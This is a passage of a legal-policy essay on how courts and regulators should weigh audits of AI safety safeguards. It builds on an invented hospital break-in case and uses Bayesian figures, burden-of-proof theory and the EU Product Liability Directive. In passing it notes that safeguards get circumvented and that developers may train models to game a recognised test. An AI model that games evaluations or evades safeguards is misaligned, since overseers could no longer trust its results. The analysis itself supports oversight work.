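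The developer may also be unwilling to hand over the model. A cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the file that contains the weights, partly solves this problem. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. The developer could lodge the fingerprint with a court or regulator before the audit. An expert on the developer's premises could later recalculate it to check whether the model had changed.

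A model file's fingerprint doesn't prove that the replies in a transcript came from that file. One way to provide evidence that they did is hardware attestation, in which the computer running the model produces a signed record of the software it used. A zero-knowledge proof could go further and prove mathematically that a reply came from the fingerprinted model without revealing the weights, but producing the proof takes much more computing than producing the reply. Brundage and colleagues include attestation and secure cryptographic logs among the methods for AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January 2026. Cen and Alur likewise consider it an open research problem to design limited-access audits that a company can't manipulate.

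In the invented dispute, these methods could show that the developer and the auditor had tested the same model with the same safeguard. The two sides would still need to compare their requests, attempts and definitions of failure to find out why one got 0.2% and the other 2%.

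## Who should bear the burden of proof, and what should rebut a finding?

A court may have to decide the hospital's case when nobody can repeat the auditor's test, perhaps because the developer has deleted the version the intruder used. How much the finding should count then depends on how often that kind of auditor reports a breach when there is one, and how often it reports one when there isn't. Nobody has measured either rate for AI audits, so the figures below are assumptions. They show how both kinds of mistake affect adverse and clean findings.

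### What a finding is worth

Suppose 4,000 developers have each promised that their safeguards will let through no more than 1% of a defined set of harmful requests, and 1,000 of them (25%) have broken the promise. An independent auditor reports a breach in 80% of the cases where there is one and in 5% of the cases where there is none. It therefore reports 800 real breaches and wrongly accuses 150 developers. Since 800 of its 950 adverse findings are right, an adverse finding raises the probability of a breach from 25% to 84%. The other 3,050 findings are clean, and 200 of those are wrong, so a clean finding lowers the probability to 7%.

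Now suppose a captured auditor examines the same developers and reports a breach in only 30% of the cases where one occurred and 3% of the cases where none did.

| | Independent auditor | Captured auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaches reported, out of 1,000 | 800 | 300 |
| Developers wrongly accused, out of 3,000 | 150 | 90 |
| Probability of a breach after an adverse finding | 84% | 77% |
| Probability of a breach after a clean finding | 7% | 19% |

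On these assumptions, capture weakens clean findings much more than adverse ones. The captured auditor rarely reports against its client, and when it does, it is usually right. But its clean finding lowers the probability that the developer broke its promise only from 25% to 19%, so a court learns little from it. The independent auditor's clean finding is 4.75 times as likely if the developer kept its promise as if it didn't, while the captured auditor's is only about 1.4 times as likely.

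The result depends on which way the auditor leans. An expert who works mainly for people suing developers might report a breach in 90% of cases where one occurred and 40% of cases where none did. An adverse finding from that expert would raise the probability of a breach from 25% to only 43%, while a clean one would lower it to 5%. A court needs to know whom the auditor depends on before it decides which findings to discount.

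The frequency of breaches matters just as much. If only 5% of developers had broken the promise, an adverse finding from the same independent auditor would raise the probability of a breach to 46%, so a court that presumed such findings true would be wrong slightly more often than right. This is a reason to be more cautious about a routine yearly audit of every developer than about an audit that follows a break-in, when the court already has some reason to suspect the safeguard.

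### When the auditor relies on the developer's data

A developer that has tested its own safeguard will usually say the audit confirms its results. Suppose the developer's clean result is about as reliable as a captured auditor's, and so lowers the probability of a breach from 25% to 19%. If an independent auditor then runs a separate test and also finds no breach, the probability falls to about 5%.

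That last step multiplies the two likelihood ratios, which is valid only if a mistake in the first test doesn't make the same mistake more likely in the second. An auditor who only reread the developer's transcripts would repeat any errors in them, such as harmful replies that a grader had counted as refusals. The second clean result would then add no information, and the probability would still be 19%. A court that multiplied the ratios anyway would estimate the risk at about a quarter of its real size.

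Most audits are probably only partly independent of the developer's evidence. The auditor may run its own tests but take its list of harmful requests from the developer, in which case both will miss any type of request that the list leaves out. No general formula corrects for this, but a court can ask which mistakes the auditor and developer would both have made, and treat the audit as new evidence only on the other points. The same applies to two outside audits that used the same requests and grading program.

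Relying on the developer's data weakens an adverse finding less than a favourable one, because a breach that shows up in records the developer chose is hard to explain away. The finding can still be wrong, for instance if the developer labelled a test run with the wrong version number and misled both the auditor and its own staff.

### How sure should the court be?

Lawyers usually express the civil standard of proof as a probability above 50%. Both adverse findings in the table meet that standard, at 84% and 77%, and both clean findings fall well short of it. So a court that looked only at the finding would reach the same verdict on a given finding whether or not the auditor was captured. The harm from capture comes earlier, when the captured auditor gives clean reports to 500 more developers that broke their promise.

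Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that courts should compare the probabilities of competing accounts instead of applying the 50% line. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the safeguard was defective and, independently, a 70% chance that the chatbot made the break-in possible. The chance that both are true is only 49%, so the hospital would lose on a strict 50% test even though each point is more likely true than not. If the court instead compares the hospital's account with each alternative, the hospital wins, because the most likely alternative has a probability of only 21%. This approach also suits a dispute over failure rates, because the developer has to offer an account that explains both the auditor's 10 failures and its own 20.

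Kaplow's more basic objection, in *Burden of Proof* (2012), is that the usual standards ignore the consequences of being wrong. A sensible doctor deciding whether to operate would consider how much the operation helps people who have the disease and hurts people who don't, not just whether the disease is more likely than not. Kaplow thinks the 50% rule owes much of its appeal to the lack of any other obvious number between 0% and 100%.

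Kaplow asks how people's behaviour changes if a court requires slightly weaker evidence. More people who do harm will expect a penalty, and some will stop. More people who do nothing wrong will also fear a mistaken verdict, and some will give up a useful activity. Kaplow calls the first effect deterrence and the second chilling. The size of each depends on how much the expected penalty rises, how many people are close to stopping, and what society gains or loses each time someone stops.

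In his example, requiring less evidence raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110, which deters anyone who would gain between 100 and 110 from it. If the act causes 300 in harm to others, society gains nearly 200 for each act deterred. The same change raises the expected penalty for a harmless act from 10 to 12, and society loses about 11 for each of those deterred. On those figures, the weaker requirement is worthwhile unless it deters more than about 18 harmless acts for every harmful one.

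For AI, this reasoning supports requiring less evidence when a defect could do severe damage and the developer could have prevented it cheaply. It supports requiring more when the likely harm is small and fear of mistaken verdicts would keep many sound products off the market. A defect in a safeguard against attacks on hospitals is closer to the first case, and a defect in a filter for rude language is closer to the second. Kaplow concedes that the data needed to set a threshold this way is not readily available. For AI it hardly exists, so his method is more useful for testing arguments about the burden of proof than for calculating a threshold.

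Kaplow thinks it plausible, though far from certain, that a high burden of proof could increase the total number of mistaken verdicts, even when it is meant to protect innocent developers. This could happen if investigations begin only after something goes wrong. A high burden then weakens deterrence, so more things go wrong and there are more investigations, each of which may blame the wrong company.

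The calculation is different for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release. Suppose that releasing a model with a defective safeguard would do $50 million of net harm, and that blocking a model with a sound one would waste $5 million. The regulator should then block a release whenever the probability of a defect is above about 9%. If a quarter of such models are defective, it should block a model it knows nothing more about. An independent auditor's clean finding lowers the probability to 7%, which is low enough to allow the release. A captured auditor's clean finding lowers it only to 19%, which is still too high. Whether the auditor is captured therefore determines whether the regulator should allow the release, although it makes no difference to the verdict in the lawsuit.

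### Who should produce the evidence?

Kaplow considers how strong the evidence must be but not who has to bring it. The usual argument is that the developer should, because it has the logs, the old versions of the model and the engineers who can explain them. Chambers' *Defective by Design* makes the same point about manufacturers generally, who know far more about their products than the people injured by them.

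An American developer might answer that the hospital can already demand documents from it before trial. That weakens the argument where the logs still exist, but a demand doesn't help if the developer never kept any logs or routinely deleted them after 30 days. The hospital also has to know what to ask for, and it may never have heard of the test the developer abandoned.

Economists have studied when a decision-maker can get the truth from someone with a reason to hide it. Suppose a developer knows its true failure rate and can either prove it or stay silent, but cannot forge the proof. A judge who understands this can treat silence as a bad sign. A developer with a 0.2% failure rate will then disclose it to avoid being mistaken for one with a 5% rate. Once the best developers have disclosed their rates, the silent ones look worse on average, so a developer at 1% also does better to disclose.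 This continues until only the developers with the highest failure rates have nothing to gain from disclosure.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that a judge may not need a second party to argue against the developer, but only if the judge knows which facts matter and what the developer wants, and reasons carefully about what the developer leaves out. If the judge is naive or poorly informed, hearing from several interested parties is generally not enough. It can be enough if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then has a reason to reveal what the other omits.

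The hospital and the developer have opposed interests, but the hospital has little evidence to reveal. An auditor can partly fill that gap by giving the hospital evidence and telling the judge which records the developer holds. The judge can then be suspicious if a particular log is missing. Without an audit, the judge may not be able to tell whether the developer is hiding a bad test or never ran one, so the reasoning about silence no longer holds.

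People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some players had private information and could choose whether to share it. They shared favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A trial is very different from a simple game, but jurors seem unlikely to do better, since most decide a single case and never learn whether they were right. A regulator that sees hundreds of developers could learn from experience.

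### Missing records

Courts can make up for this by telling jurors to draw a conclusion, called an adverse inference, against a party that fails to produce evidence. In Armory v Delamirie, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where the apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The judge told the jury to value the jewel as one of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced it. The goldsmith was the only person who could prove that it was worth less.

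American federal courts are more cautious about lost electronic records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have kept records for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and cannot replace them. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. If the party was careless and the loss harms the other side, the judge may do only what is needed to repair the harm. The hospital would therefore get little from this rule if the developer had deleted its logs on schedule, before it had reason to expect a lawsuit.

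The caution makes sense, because missing logs are evidence of a breach only if developers that committed one lose logs more often than others. If they lose them six times as often, missing logs raise the probability of a breach from an assumed 25% to 67%, but it stays at 25% if routine deletion affects all developers equally. A law could improve the evidence by requiring developers to keep safety logs for a fixed period. Routine deletion within that period would no longer be an innocent explanation, and the legislature could attach a presumption directly to the failure to keep the logs.

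### The European rule on disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), connects the duty to disclose evidence with the burden of proof. According to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted*, it will cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must write it into their own laws. It covers software as well as physical goods. Only individuals can claim under it, so a patient injured when the break-in delayed her treatment could use it, but the hospital could not.

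Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The developer can also obtain evidence it needs from her.

Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule. As the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* summarises it, the claimant has to prove that the product was defective. She must also prove her damage and the link between the two. But the court must presume a defect if:

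- the developer fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires;
- she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- she shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

A court may also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one is excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely. A similar rule covers the link between the defect and the damage. The developer may rebut all of these presumptions.

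None of the presumptions requires an auditor, but an adverse finding could help the patient at each stage. It could make her claim plausible, support her case that the chatbot broke a safety requirement, or show that a defect is likely. If the auditor reports 10 failures in 500 and the developer refuses to produce its logs, the court could presume a defect under Article 10 because of the refusal, even if it thinks poorly of the audit. The developer can avoid that presumption by disclosing the evidence it has.

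How much the last rule helps depends on the country. In a court that requires only a probability above 50%, proving that a defect is "likely" may be no easier than proving the defect. Kaplow notes that civil law countries, which include most of the EU, do not clearly separate the standards of proof for civil and criminal cases. Where judges expect to be fully convinced, a presumption that applies once a defect is shown to be likely makes a real difference.

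The campaign group TechEquity, whose principles the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, wants to go much further than the Directive. It wants developers, vendors and users of AI tools to bear the burden of proving that the tools do no harm. Under the Directive, the patient has to bring some evidence before the developer must respond. Under TechEquity's principle, read literally, the developer would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced, even if the patient had brought none. The developer would also have to prove the absence of harm, which no amount of testing can do. There is a strong case for making the developer open its files, but that doesn't mean it should lose every close case.

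### Four rules and what would rebut them

A court or legislature could give an adverse finding no special effect, weigh it by its quality, presume part of it true, or treat it as conclusive. The partial presumption would cover only facts observed and recorded by a qualified auditor, meaning one that is independent of both sides, is accredited for that kind of test, and has kept the transcripts. The table shows how four kinds of evidence would affect an adverse finding under each rule.

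| Developer's evidence | No presumption | Weight by quality | Presumption for observed facts | Conclusive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed replication | The jury weighs both tests | Lowers the weight, especially if the version and method were the same | Rebuts the finding if the version, requests and method were the same | None |
| Complete logs | The jury weighs them with the report | Lower the weight if they contradict the transcripts | Rebut the finding if they show different replies or a different version | None, unless they show that the auditor tested the wrong system |
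| A conflict of interest | The jury may trust the auditor less | Lowers the weight according to how serious it is | Removes the presumption and leaves the report as ordinary evidence | None, unless it amounts to fraud |
| A method error | The jury may prefer the developer's test | Lowers the weight according to its likely effect | Rebuts the finding if it changed what the auditor recorded | None, unless the auditor departed from the required method |

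With no presumption, the developer might win without offering any of this evidence, because the hospital has to persuade the jury either way. That result is fair when the hospital's evidence is weak, but less so when it is weak because the developer kept no logs, and the jury may not suspect that this is the reason.

Weighing the finding by its quality handles most problems in AI audits well. A judge can give full weight to the count, some to the 2% rate and none to a guess about next year. The drawback is uncertainty, which Chief Justice Roberts objected to in *Glenn*. Two judges might treat the same report differently, and appeal courts seldom interfere with such decisions.

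The limited presumption is more predictable, but its scope needs careful drafting. Farley and Lansang imagine an audit of an insurance company whose AI system sets premiums. The auditor submits test applications, finds that the system consistently quotes higher prices to people in certain parts of town, and attributes this to old accident data from a time when more young drivers lived there. The court would presume that the auditor received those quotes for those applications, but not that the old data was the cause, because that is an inference and the company may have a better explanation.

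In the invented dispute, the presumed fact would be that a named version let through 10 of the auditor's 500 requests. The developer's 0.2% figure would not rebut that, because it came from a different set of requests. The developer could still use its own test to argue that the safeguard fails less often in daily use, and the auditor would have no advantage on that point. Under this rule, the hospital would not have to prove the count, but it would still have to prove that the count matters.

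A failed replication also needs a definition. If a second auditor drew 500 fresh requests from the same pool and found five failures, chance could easily explain the difference. For the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level, the second auditor would have to find two or fewer. Even then, the court should check whether the developer repaired the safeguard between the two tests, because a pass by the repaired version wouldn't show that the first auditor was wrong about the old one.

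The legislature would still have to say whether the limited presumption is Thayer's kind or Morgan's. The choice matters less for a recorded count than for an estimated rate, because complete logs and genuine transcripts should agree on what the chatbot wrote. If they don't, an expert can usually find out which is wrong.

In the example of the 4,000 developers, the independent auditor wrongly accused 150, and all 150 would lose if its findings were conclusive. Suppose instead that the law allowed rebuttal, and that 80% of the wrongly accused developers could clear themselves with logs or a new test, while 5% of the guilty developers the auditor caught would also escape. Mistaken adverse findings would fall from 150 to 30, but 40 correct ones would be overturned. The probability that a surviving adverse finding was right would rise from 84% to 96%. These numbers are assumptions too, but rebuttal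 will improve the results whenever it is much easier for innocent developers than for guilty ones, which is more likely when developers keep good logs.

The same reasoning gives less support to a rebuttable presumption for clean findings, because the hospital or the patient would have to rebut them without the developer's logs. If the auditor were captured, 700 developers that broke their promise would hold clean findings, and very few of the people they harmed could prove the breach. California's abandoned presumption of due care would have left injured people with the same problem.

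### Objections to a presumption

A presumption could make developers less willing to let auditors in. If an adverse finding puts the developer at a disadvantage in court, a cautious company will refuse a voluntary audit or keep it shallow. This is a form of the chilling that Kaplow describes, and it would do the most harm among developers that are now fairly open. A law that requires audits, like the one in Illinois, prevents refusal, though a developer can still be slow to hand over files. The rule also must not reward obstruction. If only auditors with full access could get the presumption, a developer could defeat it by withholding some files. A better rule would ignore any gap in access that the developer caused without good reason.

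Auditors who test a public chatbot from outside need less cooperation, but they face other obstacles. Farley and Lansang quote one such auditor as saying the biggest barrier is "probably legal", because American computer-crime law might treat breaking a website's terms of service as an offence. In 2020 a federal court declined to apply the law that way to researchers, though Farley and Lansang say the worry has persisted. Explicit legal protection for careful testing would help. Where audits remain voluntary and outside testing is risky, the objection about access is a good one, and a presumption in favour of auditors' findings might leave courts with fewer of them.

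Another objection is that auditors would become regulators whom nobody elected and nobody could easily remove. The coalition of consumer and children's groups that opposed the early version of SB 813 raised this concern about private certifiers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the coalition complained that the attorney general could revoke a certifier's status for a misleading application only if it was "materially" misleading, and for ignoring its own plan only if the certifier did so systematically. The coalition also thought the bill would require the attorney general to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

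Those certifiers would have judged whether developers were careful enough, which is much closer to regulation than counting failures is. Restricting the presumption to observed facts leaves that judgement with courts and public agencies. Auditors would still have some power, because how they choose the requests and define a failure can decide how bad the count looks. A public body could reduce that power by approving the test method in advance, after hearing from developers and from people who might be harmed. Farley and Lansang favour a similar arrangement, in which professional auditors follow set standards under government oversight.

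The objection that a mistaken finding could halt sales of a safe product is harder to dismiss, as the withdrawn *Consumer Reports* article on car seats shows. Even for the reliable auditor in the example, about one adverse finding in six is wrong. If only 5% of developers have broken their promise, more than half of its adverse findings are wrong. A regulator that halted sales after every adverse finding would block many sound products, and their users might switch to something worse.

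Much of this harm is avoidable if a finding leads first to a quick second test. If 5% of developers are in breach, a developer with one adverse finding has a 46% probability of being in breach, and a second finding from an equally good auditor raises that to 93%. The second auditor has to use new requests and its own graders, or it may repeat the first one's mistake. While the regulator waits for the retest, a short pause in sales may be justified even at 46% if the possible harm is severe, provided that the pause ends automatically if the retest is late or finds no breach. For a minor defect, the product can stay on sale. A presumption that applies only in lawsuits for past damage would not stop sales, though a developer that fears such lawsuits might withdraw the product.

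Finally, a presumption could keep bad methods in use. Once findings from a recognised test carry a legal presumption, auditors have little reason to try a better test that lacks one. Developers may also train their models to do well on the recognised test, which would make a clean result less informative each year.

The early version of SB 813 contained a partial remedy. A certifier's designation would have expired after three years, and the attorney general could have revoked it sooner if new technology had made the certifier's methods obsolete. Lawmakers could apply the same rules to individual test methods, but with a shorter term, because people find new ways around safeguards within months. Letting developers rebut a finding by showing an error in the test method also helps, because each successful challenge shows auditors what to change. But a developer will only challenge methods that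 make its product look bad, so someone else, such as a public laboratory, would have to look for errors that make products look safer than they are.
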